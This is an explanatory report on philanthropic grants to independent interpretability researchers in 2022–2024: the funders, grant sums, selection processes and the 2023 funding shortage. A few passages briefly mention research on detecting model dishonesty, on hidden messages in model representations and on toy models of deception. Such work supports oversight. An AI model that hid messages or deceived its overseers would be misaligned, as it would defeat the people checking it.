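# Grants to independent interpretability researchers, 2022–2024, and where the recipients went

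## Who were the independent interpretability researchers, and why did they need grants?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In 2022 the field was young and had few jobs, and some researchers had no employer and lived on grants. These grants usually covered a few months and ranged from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. The money came from a few philanthropic funds, mainly the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and, in 2023, a single round called Lightspeed Grants. The people who ran these funds worried that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and they hoped that seeing how a model reaches its outputs would make dangerous models easier to catch.

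Independent researchers have no employer or university post that pays for their research. They were at very different stages of their careers. Neel Nanda had worked at the AI company Anthropic with Chris Olah, one of the field's founders. By the time Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda had left and was doing independent research and producing teaching material for newcomers. Joseph Bloom took ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering, and then found circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out one task) in a small model. Others were still moving into the field from subjects such as mathematics.

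### What the research involves

Training a neural network adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are good, but it doesn't reveal how the network produces them. Interpretability researchers try to work that out, a task that Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* compares to recovering a program's source code from its compiled binary. In practice, a researcher loads a trained model, records its internal activity (the "activations") on some text, edits that activity and checks how the output changes. Single neurons are the obvious unit to study, but they are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A probable reason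 is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to undo this packing. It takes the model's activity at one point, a list of numbers x, and rewrites it as a sum of features, each with a strength c. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and α sets the balance between them. This produces a long dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at any moment, and with luck each one stands for a single thing. One of their features is active mostly on apostrophes. When they subtracted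 it from the model's activity, the main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next piece of text, which makes sense if the model relies on that feature to write words like "let's". Apostrophes are an easy case, though. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the first five features in one dictionary, and these scored between −0.11 and 0.57 at predicting when the features would be active, where a perfect description would score 1.

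### Why they had no employer

There were few paid jobs in interpretability. In an overview of the field from late 2022, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, named only five organisations working on it: itself, Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and the non-profit laboratory Redwood Research. Most of the work happened outside universities, and Conjecture's researchers doubted that it was wise to wait for people to advance through academia if powerful AI might arrive soon. They found independent researchers hard to count but thought their number was "surging".

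Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the LTFF, explained the decision to fund Bloom in Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023. He would have preferred Bloom to join a safety organisation, because he thought people generally get more done inside one, and he encouraged him to apply. But competition for those jobs was so stiff that Larsen expected Bloom not to get an offer, and in that case he thought it "great to pay him" to work alone.

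Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, which houses the LTFF, wrote in the same report that many grantees could easily take jobs in big tech or finance. He was defending the size of the fund's grants, so he had a reason to rate their prospects highly, but the claim is plausible for people who can write machine-learning code. However, these researchers could not easily find a salary for interpretability work.

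They could do the work alone because the tools were public and the models were small. Standard machine-learning software helps programmers run models fast but does little to help them look inside, and Conjecture's researchers called the lack of good tooling a strong barrier to newcomers. Nanda responded with a software library, first named EasyTransformer and later TransformerLens, that lets a user read and edit a language model's activations with a few lines of code. Callum McDougall wrote tutorials for it, with exercises and solutions. Nanda also published a list of 200 open problems, rated by difficulty, so that a beginner with no supervisor had somewhere to start.

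The hardware cost very little. In *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends starting with a free online notebook, which can handle models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium, about 300 million parameters. For anyone who outgrows that, he suggests a rented notebook at $8 a month. Simple experiments on small models should take minutes. He thinks models larger than 6 or 7 billion parameters are not worth the trouble. Training a language model is the expensive step, but for most projects somebody else had already trained one and released it.

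The SAE paper gives an idea of how close independent researchers could get to the work of a well-funded lab. Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied two public models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and the three lead authors gave Gmail addresses for correspondence. For one of their experiments, they trained SAEs on about 7 million activations. Bricken and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic and published on the same method that year, trained theirs on 8 billion. They found that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret, so a small budget was a disadvantage. Still, the Anthropic team acknowledged Cunningham and colleagues' manuscript as independent work on the same approach.

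With computing this cheap, the main expense was the researcher's own rent and food. A grant paid for time to do research but didn't provide supervision, and Nanda warned that doing important original research as a first project is very hard without a mentor.

### Four kinds of grant

The LTFF published its grants in one list without sorting them by type, but four kinds recur. Two are plain stipends, which are grants that pay a person's living costs during research or study. A stipend is not a wage and does not come with health insurance or an office. The examples below are all from Bergal and colleagues.

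| Kind of grant | What it pays for | Example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipend | Living costs during work on a stated project | Joshua Reiners, four months, to find the most interpretable directions in the early layers of GPT-2 Small | $16,300 |
| Upskilling grant | Living costs while a person learns the field | An anonymous mathematician, three months, with the replication of an interpretability paper as one goal | $5,300 |
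| Extension after a mentorship programme | More time on work that began under a mentor | An anonymous scholar of SERI MATS, six months, on alignment and interpretability | $48,000 |
| Seed money | The first costs of a new organisation | Jessica Rumbelow, one year, to start Leap Laboratories | $195,000 |

Research stipends and upskilling grants could overlap. One anonymous grantee received $43,600 for seven months of both interpretability research and training in machine-learning engineering.

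SERI MATS, now called MATS, paired new alignment researchers with established ones for eight weeks. Parikh thought highly of the programme but saw it as a drawback that scholars had fewer natural routes into a managed job than company interns, who can often stay on under the same manager. Many scholars therefore went on to LTFF grants for their own projects or extended their work with the same mentor.

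Upskilling grants raised a legal difficulty because the LTFF is part of a charity, which has to show that its spending benefits the public. That is harder when the money pays for one person's education. Oliver Habryka explained in the fund's previous report, *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, that he had passed one applicant to a private funder for this reason. By 2023 the fund's lawyers wanted a note on the matter in the next report. The note justifies upskilling grants by saying that recipients learn enough about risks such as advanced AI to work on them, or even change careers to do so.

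### Who paid

The LTFF is a fund within EA Funds, which collects donations from people in effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited money. The fund's managers, who often work part-time, evaluate applications and vote on them. The fund was already paying for interpretability work before 2022. In late 2021, for instance, it gave $14,125 to someone with the pseudonym Gurkenglas to spend three months on a tool that shows what the modules of a network do.

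Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, so it indirectly paid for much of the LTFF's spending on stipends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant programme that advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and several other funders on where to give.

The newest and most ambitious funder was the FTX Future Fund, the charitable project of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened in February 2022 and planned to distribute at least $100 million and up to $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Even the lower figure is about eight times what the LTFF paid out in the sixteen months from January 2022. The Future Fund backed many kinds of projects, and interpretability researchers would have received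 only a small part of the money. But they shared a pool of funding with everyone else working on the long-term risks of AI, and that pool suddenly looked very large.

### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 FTX could not repay its customers and went bankrupt. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November and wrote in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022).

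Anyone with such a promise lost income they had planned around. Everyone else felt the effect more slowly. People who might have gone to the Future Fund now had to apply elsewhere, and at the end of the year the LTFF raised its funding bar, the rating that an application must reach. FTX was one cause of the funding shortage. Linchuan Zhang, another LTFF fund manager, also pointed to the end of near-zero interest rates and of the high start-up valuations that went with them. A researcher four months into a six-month stipend had two months of funding left, and a renewal depended on funds that now had less money.

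The collapse also made the funders question how much they paid. Habryka had set stipends at roughly 30% below what a person would earn in industry. He now wondered whether the LTFF should pay much less so that it could survive the next shock, even though it would lose a good deal of talent. He also thought the new public attention to AI risk might bring in enough money to make the cut unnecessary, or might draw in so many people that pay would fall anyway. He had not decided when the report came out.

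New money arrived in June 2023, when Habryka (2023) announced a $5 million round in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*. Tallinn was the main funder, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that Habryka leads, ran the round. Individuals could ask for anything from $5,000 to $5 million on a form that should take an hour or two. Habryka, who had worked for two of the existing grantmakers, complained that their applicants could wait months for an answer and couldn't plan in the meantime. Lightspeed aimed to reply within 60 days, or within 14 to applicants who asked for a faster decision. Members of an SFF programme for quick "speculation grants" could fund urgent applications from their balances in that programme. Habryka remained a fund manager at the LTFF throughout, so Lightspeed increased the money available more than the variety of people who judged applications.

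Manifund, which began making grants of this kind at about the same time, widened the range of people judging applications. It came from the team behind Manifold Markets, a forecasting website that the LTFF had supported with $200,000 in February 2022. Manifund uses regranting, in which chosen individuals each receive a budget and make grants at their own discretion. A researcher who applied there had to persuade one of these regrantors, whereas the LTFF would have put the application to a vote.

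## How much money reached them, and from whom?

From January 2022 to September 2023, the LTFF and Lightspeed awarded at least 38 grants, worth $2.05 million, for projects whose public descriptions mention interpretability or the inside of a network. Neither funder published this total. It was compiled from their grant lists and depends on which grants are counted. Including the doubtful cases would raise it to 45 grants and $2.55 million. Leaving out Lightspeed's second instalment and the grants that paid for something other than researchers' time would lower it to about $1.5 million.

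### Which grants count

A grant counts if its public description mentions interpretability, something inside a network (such as neurons or circuits), or a method for studying a network's internals (such as sparse autoencoders). The description is usually a single line stating the grant's purpose. Joshua Reiners's grant to search for interpretable directions in GPT-2 Small clearly counts. Thomas Woodside's $50,000 grant for research projects relevant to AI alignment doesn't, even if he used it for interpretability research, because the description mentions none of these.

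A grant is borderline if its description lacks these words but the project was probably about how networks work internally. Borderline grants have their own column in the table.

| Funder and period | Grants | Sum | Median | Range | With borderline grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 16 | $987,960 | $36,800 | $2,500–$220,000 | 21 grants, $1,429,342 |
| LTFF, May to September 2023 | 14 | $534,902 | $40,000 | $7,400–$70,000 | 15 grants, $541,538 |
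| Lightspeed, 2023 | 8 | $529,100 | $67,750 | $1,000–$116,500 | 9 grants, $581,100 |
| Total | 38 | $2,051,962 | $42,300 | $1,000–$220,000 | 45 grants, $2,551,980 |

These are the sums the funders awarded, before tax and expenses. The totals are a minimum for 2022–2024 because they leave out LTFF grants made after September 2023, Manifund's regrants, and any money Open Philanthropy gave directly to individuals.

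### The LTFF up to April 2023

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants on all subjects, an average of about $37,000 each. Sixteen of the grants that Bergal and colleagues list for those months meet the rule.

| Recipient | Date | Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darryl Wright | March 2022 | Discouraging networks from learning neurons that respond to unrelated things, plus a second project on crowdsourcing alignment research | $150,000 |
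| Anonymous | April 2022 | A PhD on what inclines networks towards being interpretable | $63,259 |
| Nicholas Greig | April 2022 | Interpretability research | $12,990 |
| Anonymous | June 2022 | Interpretability research and engineering skills | $43,600 |
| Anonymous | September 2022 | More time after SERI MATS | $48,000 |
| Hoagy Cunningham | October 2022 | Preventing hidden messages in interpretable representations | $20,000 |
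| Max Lamparth | February 2023 | Interpretability methods for large language models | $2,500 |
| Joseph Bloom | February 2023 | Circuits in decision transformers | $50,000 |
| Andrei Alexandru | February 2023 | Computing for an interpretability challenge | $11,300 |
| David Lindner and Jeremy Scheurer | March 2023 | A place on Redwood Research's interpretability programme | $4,300 |
| Jessica Rumbelow | March 2023 | Seed money for Leap Laboratories | $195,000 |
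| Alexander Turner and team | March 2023 | Understanding and controlling what drives a network's decisions | $115,411 |
| Anonymous | March 2023 | Training, with a replication of an interpretability paper | $5,300 |
| Andrey Tumas | March 2023 | Theory of interpretable world models | $30,000 |
| Alexander Turner | April 2023 | A year on shard theory and interpretability | $220,000 |
| Joshua Reiners | April 2023 | Interpretable directions in GPT-2 Small | $16,300 |

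The sum of $987,960 gives a misleading picture of what a typical recipient got. Wright, Rumbelow and Turner account for $680,411 of it, in four grants. The other twelve grants average less than $26,000. Wright's money also covered a project that had nothing to do with interpretability, and Turner's $115,411 paid five people as well as their travel and office space. The fund had approved his $220,000 stipend but had not yet paid it when the report came out. (Shard theory, the other half of that grant, is an account of how training gives an AI its values.)

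The LTFF made six of the sixteen interpretability grants in the thirteen months to January 2023 and the other ten in the next three months. The fund had raised its bar by then, so the increase can't be explained by grants becoming easier to get. Total applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023, which is far too little to account for it. More people were probably trying to enter the field. Some applicants may also have started to write "interpretability" on projects that they would have described differently a year earlier, and a count based on descriptions can't separate the two effects.

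Five borderline grants would add $441,382. Three of them, worth a total of $223,902, paid for research into modularity, or whether and why a network divides into parts that work fairly independently. Lucius Bushnaq was a recipient of two of these three. Another $50,000 went to Nicky Pochinkov, a SERI MATS scholar who wanted to better understand how machine-learning models work.

The largest borderline grant, $167,480, went to Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos. The grant's one-line description covers only their plan to expand a paper called "Discovering Latent Knowledge". Thomas Larsen explained in a longer note that the paper looks for a direction in a model's activations that represents whether a statement is true. He thought that connecting this method to mechanistic interpretability was one of the team's two best ideas. His note is enough evidence to count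 the grant, but most LTFF grants have no such note, so counting this one would mean judging grants by different amounts of evidence.

The rule can also be too broad for a count of independent researchers. Rumbelow's grant went to an organisation, the anonymous PhD student was at a university, and Alexandru's grant paid for computing. Without those three grants, the first period has thirteen grants totalling $718,401.

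The report has some internal inconsistencies. Its header gives total grants as $12.6 million, but the text below gives the amount paid as $12.16 million. An event for the winners of an alignment contest appears as $72,000 in the list and $54,543 in the longer notes. But the amounts match for the interpretability grants that appear in both the list and the notes (Bloom's, Rumbelow's and Turner's two).

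### The LTFF from May 2023

The LTFF's next report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), lists 141 grants totalling $5.36 million. The average grant was almost unchanged at about $38,000, but the fund made fewer grants each month, so its monthly payments fell from about $760,000 to about $490,000.

The fund's public database lists at least fourteen interpretability grants from the second and third quarters of 2023. None is in the earlier report, which runs to the end of April, so they were presumably made later.

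| Recipient | Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nathaniel Monson | Six months of learning interpretability from Neel Nanda's curriculum | $70,000 |
| Anonymous | Six months of support for a move into interpretability | $63,242 |
| Bryce Meyer | Open-source interpretability tools | $50,000 |
| Anonymous | Learning interpretability through toy models of deception | $48,000 |
| Bilal Chughtai | Six months of research with David Bau as mentor | $41,000 |
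| Logan Smith | Sparse autoencoders | $40,000 |
| Zach Furman | Research experience before PhD applications | $40,000 |
| Alexander Turner | Academic publication of interpretability and steering results | $40,000 |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Scaling up a sparse coding project | $35,300 |
| Sviatoslav Chalnev | Six months of research and training | $35,000 |
| Alexander Turner | Five months of shared office space | $30,000 |
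| Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski | Extracting concepts from inside models | $27,260 |
| Aidan Ewart | Part-time research on language models | $7,700 |
| Anonymous | Part-time research under Nanda | $7,400 |

None of these fourteen grants is very large, and the median of $40,000 is close to the average of about $38,000. Together they make up a tenth of everything the LTFF paid out over the eleven months, though they come from fewer than half of those months. In the earlier period, interpretability received about 8% of the fund's money. The only borderline case is a $6,636 grant to Guillaume Corlouer, who studied how transformers carry out searches.

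Two of the fourteen also appear in the report by Zhang and colleagues. Both sums match, but the names and purposes match less well. The database lists Turner as the recipient of the $40,000 for academic publication, while the report lists Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid as the recipients, with the non-profit FAR AI handling the money. The four grants with Turner's name in the two lists add up to $405,411, more than a quarter of the LTFF's interpretability total, but he shared at least part of that money with others.

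Logan Smith's case is a bigger problem for the count. The LTFF gave him $40,000 every six months for two years. The stated purpose in January 2022 was to build language-model tools to help alignment researchers, and in September 2022 it was shard theory. No description mentions sparse autoencoders until 2023. Zhang and colleagues use the 2022 wording about tools for the grant they discuss, then praise the sparse autoencoder results that Smith and his team had published. The rule used here counts $40,000 of his funding and excludes the $80,000 from 2022, some of which may have paid for the work that led him to interpretability.

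Cunningham's first grant was for work on steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking content, and counts as an interpretability grant only because its description contains the word "interpretable". These funders often backed a person for another half-year and let the topic change, so a one-line description written at the start is a poor guide to how such a grant was used.

### Lightspeed's two instalments

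The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published Lightspeed's results in a table alongside its own grants. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants across all subjects, nearly twice the $5 million that Oliver Habryka had announced in June. Seven entries have "Interpretability" in the title, and an eighth, "Shard Theory Model Internals", also meets the rule. The ninth entry in the table below is borderline.

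| Entry | First tranche | Second tranche | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll Developmental Interpretability | $31,900 | $19,000 | $50,900 |
| Farnik Interpretability | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Hiremath Interpretability Tools | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Jose Interpretability Research | $47,300 | $3,000 | $50,300 |
| Levoso Algorithm Interpretability | $0 | $86,000 | $86,000 |
| Nabeshima Interpretability Study | $69,900 | $19,000 | $88,900 |
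| Shai Interpretability Research | $57,500 | $18,000 | $75,500 |
| *Seven entries with the word in the title* | *$266,600* | *$146,000* | *$412,600* |
| Shard Theory Model Internals | $96,500 | $20,000 | $116,500 |
| Bloom's Trajectory Models Study (borderline) | $0 | $52,000 | $52,000 |

Lightspeed divided its money into two tranches. The table gives each grant's total with the first tranche in brackets, so the second is the difference between the two figures. Across all subjects, the first tranche comes to about $5.7 million, slightly more than Habryka had announced. The second looks like money that the funders added later, though the table's notes don't give a reason for the split.

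Some recipients' grants were entirely in one tranche, such as Levoso's $86,000 in the second and Farnik's $60,000 in the first. The table has no payment dates, so it doesn't show whether the second tranche was paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund included both tranches in the $21.29 million it expected the combined rounds to distribute, so it evidently meant to pay both. But the cautious figure for Lightspeed counts only the first tranche, which comes to $363,100 for the eight entries that meet the rule.

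Only the titles indicate what these nine grants funded, because the columns for the purpose and the receiving charity refer to a forthcoming Lightspeed announcement. "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study" is almost certainly Joseph Bloom's. The decision transformers he studied for the LTFF learn from trajectories, which are records of what an agent saw, did and gained. He was probably continuing his interpretability work, but the title doesn't mention it. "Monson Energy Surface Extraction" ($62,800) may belong in the count if the recipient is the Nathaniel Monson whom the LTFF paid to learn interpretability, but the title is too obscure to tell, so the grant is not included even among the borderline ones.

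The seven entries with "interpretability" in their title make up 4.3% of Lightspeed's $9.62 million, a smaller share than interpretability had at the LTFF. Lightspeed also gave six-figure sums to organisations, including $472,577 to FAR AI, under the label "General Support". The table doesn't show any interpretability work done inside those organisations, but independent researchers would not have done it.

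### The donors behind the funds

Open Philanthropy provided 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. If every grant drew on donors in proportion to what they gave, Open Philanthropy paid for roughly $150,000 of the $337,849 in interpretability grants that the LTFF made that year. The fund then tried to become more independent. In mid-2023 Open Philanthropy agreed to add two dollars for each dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million in total, and Zhang and colleagues report that donors used up the whole offer. Open Philanthropy's share of each interpretability grant in the following months cannot be calculated from the published figures, but it was probably still large.

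The Survival and Flourishing Fund attributes the entire Lightspeed column in its table to Jaan Tallinn, but its text describes him only as the largest funder. Tallinn also supported the LTFF. The table lists $197,659 for the LTFF through Lightspeed, including $69,600 in the first tranche, and another $564,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own round. Together these would cover about a seventh of what the LTFF paid out from May 2023 to March 2024.

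The Lightspeed total above excludes the money for the LTFF, so no grant to a researcher is counted twice. But a researcher who applied to both funds in the summer of 2023 was asking for money that came partly from the same donor.

### What anonymity hides

LTFF grantees could ask to have their names, or the whole grant, left out of the public reports. Anonymous entries still list an amount and a purpose, so the missing names don't affect the funding total. Seven of the thirty LTFF grants counted here are anonymous, totaling $278,801.

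In the first period, 52 grantees who received a total of $1.41 million asked the fund not to report their grants at all. In the second period, 13 grantees who received a total of $529,819 did the same. If interpretability received the same share of the unreported money as of the reported money, it would add four or five grants and about $190,000 to the total.

That estimate is probably high, because interpretability researchers have less reason to stay anonymous. Several of the anonymous people in the first list were heading for think tanks or the civil service, where a link to this kind of funder might be awkward, and Zhang describes work on dangerous information as one of the original reasons for secrecy. The missing grants could add at most $1.94 million, which would nearly double the total, but only if all of them went to interpretability.

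Zhang suspects that some grantees ask for anonymity simply because having their funding sources public can be annoying. He understands why an individual would want that, but he has become slightly more opposed to anonymous grants because they make it harder for everyone else to see what the fund does. At least one fellow manager disagreed.

The 38 grants had between 26 and 34 lead recipients, not counting the colleagues who shared their money. The 23 LTFF grants with named recipients went to nineteen lead recipients, since Turner had four and Cunningham two. Lightspeed's table adds seven new surnames and one project without a name. That project and the seven anonymous grants could have gone to as many as eight more people, or to people named elsewhere in the lists.

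## How did the funds choose, and why did they become stricter?

The LTFF's part-time managers, most of whom also worked in the field they were funding, rated applications. Lightspeed had about five evaluators and an algorithm that combined their preferences. Both funds were willing to back a project that one evaluator strongly favoured, even if the others were unmoved. In 2023 the LTFF ran short of money and had to refuse or delay applications that it would have funded a year earlier. It also raised its standard for interpretability in particular.

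### From application to payment at the LTFF

Anyone could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) at any time of year. The fund rejected some applications immediately and assigned each of the others to one manager, called the principal investigator, who assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold, which was 2.9 when the fund described this system to donors in August 2023.

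A score of zero was supposed to mean that a grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score that it would do harm, but managers used the scale in different ways. One explained in the comments that if a grant seemed slightly harmful but they weren't sure, they usually gave it a low positive score so that a more confident colleague could outvote them. Another gave such grants a negative score and offered to withdraw it. Managers tried to score precisely only when a grant was close to the threshold. A representative of the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that the fund explicitly estimated cost-effectiveness for only 5–20% of grants.

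The managers disagreed about some applications. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for people entering AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported its $99,330 grant, but the two other managers who examined it in detail doubted that it met the bar. The fund approved the grant in a vote.

The LTFF generally favoured projects that one manager was very excited about and the others were neutral on. Zhang reasons that one person's strong enthusiasm is a better sign of a rare big success than mild approval from everybody. Averaging scores doesn't produce this preference by itself, because scores of 5, 2 and 2 have the same average as three scores of 3. The preference presumably came from discussion and from managers who didn't let their own doubts block a colleague's favourite.

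Bergal and colleagues report a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. Payment could take longer, and several of the grants in their report had been approved but not yet paid.

### Joseph Bloom's $50,000

The LTFF published detailed reasons for only a few of its interpretability grants. Its note on Joseph Bloom, who received $50,000 in February 2023, shows how a fund manager judged an applicant who had no employer and wanted to continue his own project.

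Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, began with the circuits that Bloom had found in a decision transformer. He thought the write-up was solid, and it changed some of his expectations about the mechanisms that reinforcement learning (training by reward) produces inside a model. He was most excited by what he called "preference directions", which Bloom had constructed in the space where the model represents its inputs. Larsen saw them as a first step towards "retargeting the search", a proposal to find the part of a model that pursues goals and direct it at a goal people have chosen. But he thought retargeting would require a much better understanding of the circuits that do the optimising.

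He also believed that few people were studying the insides of models trained by reinforcement learning, and that the subject mattered for safety. The only outside evidence in his note is a reference that placed Bloom among the top three participants in the ARENA course and described him as very motivated.

Larsen thought people usually got more done inside an organisation, so his decision depended on what Bloom would do without the grant. He expected Bloom to look for other funding and, if that failed, to seek a job as a research engineer at an organisation such as Redwood Research, Conjecture or Ought. By Larsen's reasoning, a grant that kept Bloom out of such a job would have been a mistake. The case for the grant therefore relied heavily on a guess that nobody would hire Bloom, which Larsen supported only by noting how competitive the jobs were.

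By the time the report came out, Bloom had received further funding, and Anthropic had mentioned him in its May update.

### Four applicants from SERI MATS

Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos received $167,480 between them. In assessing them, Larsen explicitly asked whether their project would help with alignment if it succeeded and how likely the team was to succeed.

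They wanted to extend "Discovering Latent Knowledge", whose search for a direction that represents truth relies on the constraint that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1.

Larsen was lukewarm about how much the project could help. He thought that even in a good outcome, the method would catch dishonesty only in average cases and would stop working if developers trained a model against it. A company whose detector found dishonesty would know its model was dangerous but would have no way to fix it. He still saw some value in the warning, because it could help persuade people to stop before they built something more capable.

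The team's members had done reasonable work at SERI MATS, including starting to replicate the paper, but their application was not very specific and none of them had an established research record. Larsen liked the project's link to mechanistic interpretability and the plan to evaluate two statements at once, which would add further constraints, such as that "p and q" can't be more probable than p alone. He wrote that these ideas "don't seem amazing" but were reasonable to try. He became much more excited about the project because of strong references from Collin Burns, the paper's first author, and John Wentworth, a SERI MATS mentor.

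The grant was about $42,000 per person, not much less than Bloom received, although Bloom had a finished result to show. A reference from a respected researcher could evidently make up for a thin record. This favoured applicants who already knew such researchers, and a mentorship programme was one of the easiest ways for a newcomer to meet them.

Managers did not have to believe in a research direction to support a grant. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Alexander Turner's $220,000 grant, strongly disagreed with most of the directions Turner had chosen over the years, but counted the grants to Turner among the LTFF's best in recent years. Turner's approach, which Habryka thought fruitless, had produced more insight than he expected, and he considered it especially important to reward work that showed he was at least partly wrong.

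### Lightspeed and the S-Process

Lightcone and the funders chose Lightspeed's evaluators for their general reasoning ability and for how many applicants and referees they knew. Habryka wanted the short form to require little more than an explanation of why the project was a good idea and why the applicant suited it. Staff held weekly calls where people could fill in the form and ask questions. Lightspeed planned to assess how much good the urgent grants on its 14-day track seemed to have done, and to raise or lower the budgets of the evaluators who made them.

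Lightspeed used the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process") for the main round, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses. Each evaluator specifies how valuable the next dollar would be to every project, given how much the project already has (a marginal value function). The funders decide how much money each evaluator should allocate, and an algorithm then calculates the grants.

Suppose researchers X and Y each need $40,000. Evaluator A has $50,000 to allocate and likes both researchers, but prefers X. Evaluator B has $40,000 and thinks X's project is worthless. The evaluators value each successive $10,000 as follows.

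| | First $10,000 | Second | Third | Fourth | Any more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's values for X | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| A's values for Y | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B's values for X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B's values for Y | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

In the version the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes, the evaluators take turns. If they allocate $10,000 at a time, A gives the first $10,000 to X, where it is worth 9, and B gives the next $10,000 to Y, where it is worth 8. After four turns each, both researchers have their $40,000, and A has $10,000 left for somebody else.

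Habryka describes a different procedure for Lightspeed, which gives X and Y the same amounts but splits the cost differently. The algorithm starts with what each evaluator would do alone. A would give $40,000 to X and $10,000 to Y, while B would give $40,000 to Y. Together they would give Y $10,000 too much, so the algorithm refunds $5,000 to each. A ignores B's spending and puts the refund back into Y. Y again has too much, so each evaluator gets $2,500 back, and the steps repeat until the refunds are tiny. In the end A pays $10,000 towards Y's grant and B pays $30,000, which leaves B with $10,000 for another applicant.

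Either way, X gets the full amount even though B sees no value in the project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. X might have done worse at the LTFF, where a 5 from A and a 0 from B would have averaged 2.5, below the August 2023 threshold.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators discussed the algorithm's results and revised their values before the final calculation. Lightspeed's funders could change how much they gave, or withdraw altogether, after seeing the evaluations. Habryka admitted that the method used "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible assumptions".

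### The shortage of 2023

Applications to the LTFF had been rising since before 2022, from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The managers thought that the quality was rising too. But there was less money for this kind of work after FTX collapsed, and the LTFF had little in reserve because it generally didn't save money from one year to the next.

On 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,871 in reserve, about what it had been spending each month that spring. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the applications that its managers had judged good enough to fund.

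The fund also raised its standard for making grants. To show donors what this meant, it ranked six months of real applications by score, worked out how many of them different budgets would cover, and wrote fictional examples based on the applications at each level.

| Period | Threshold | Matching budget for six months | Fictional applicant above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | $7.5 million | A computer science PhD graduate whose earlier training grant had brought no substantial results ($85,000 for a year) |
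| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | $5 million | A recent master's graduate working with a senior researcher on safety evaluations ($75,000 for nine months) |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | Between $1 million and $5 million | A researcher with a machine-learning PhD and a new approach to interpretability ($120,000 for a year) |

Beginners were the most exposed to the higher threshold. Linchuan Zhang described a common borderline applicant as a late undergraduate or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to do independent research. A well-known mentor might be excited about the project, but the fund's managers were not. The median application of this kind would have just passed before November 2022 but fallen slightly short of the 2.5 threshold used afterwards.

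As its bar rose, the LTFF's acceptance rate fell by about half. Excluding immediate rejections, the fund approved 50.0% of applications from January 2022 to April 2023, but only 23.7% (159 of 672) from May 2023 to March 2024. Including them, the rate fell from 37.4% to 19.3%. The fund received 825 applications in the second period, or 75 a month, which was fewer than it was receiving in early 2023, so a rise in applications doesn't explain the fall. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the first rise in the bar, at the end of 2022, would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year, and the fund raised the bar several more times in 2023.

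The fund's bar for grants peaked around September 2023. Donations and Open Philanthropy's matching offer then allowed the fund to lower it, and by the fund's 2024 report the bar was back to about its early 2023 level.

Not everyone whose application was on hold knew about it. A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 report had spoken to an applicant who had never heard of the hold. Another person had applied at the end of April, sent two emails over the next four months and received no reply. The fund apologised for this.

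Interpretability researchers did fairly well during the shortage. The Long-Term Future Fund lists at least ten interpretability grants, worth $389,347, for August to October 2023, although managers may have approved some of them before the bar was at its highest. Half of the ten grant descriptions mention a supervisor, a research group or SERI MATS. In August, for example, Bilal Chughtai received $48,084 for a project that Neel Nanda would supervise.

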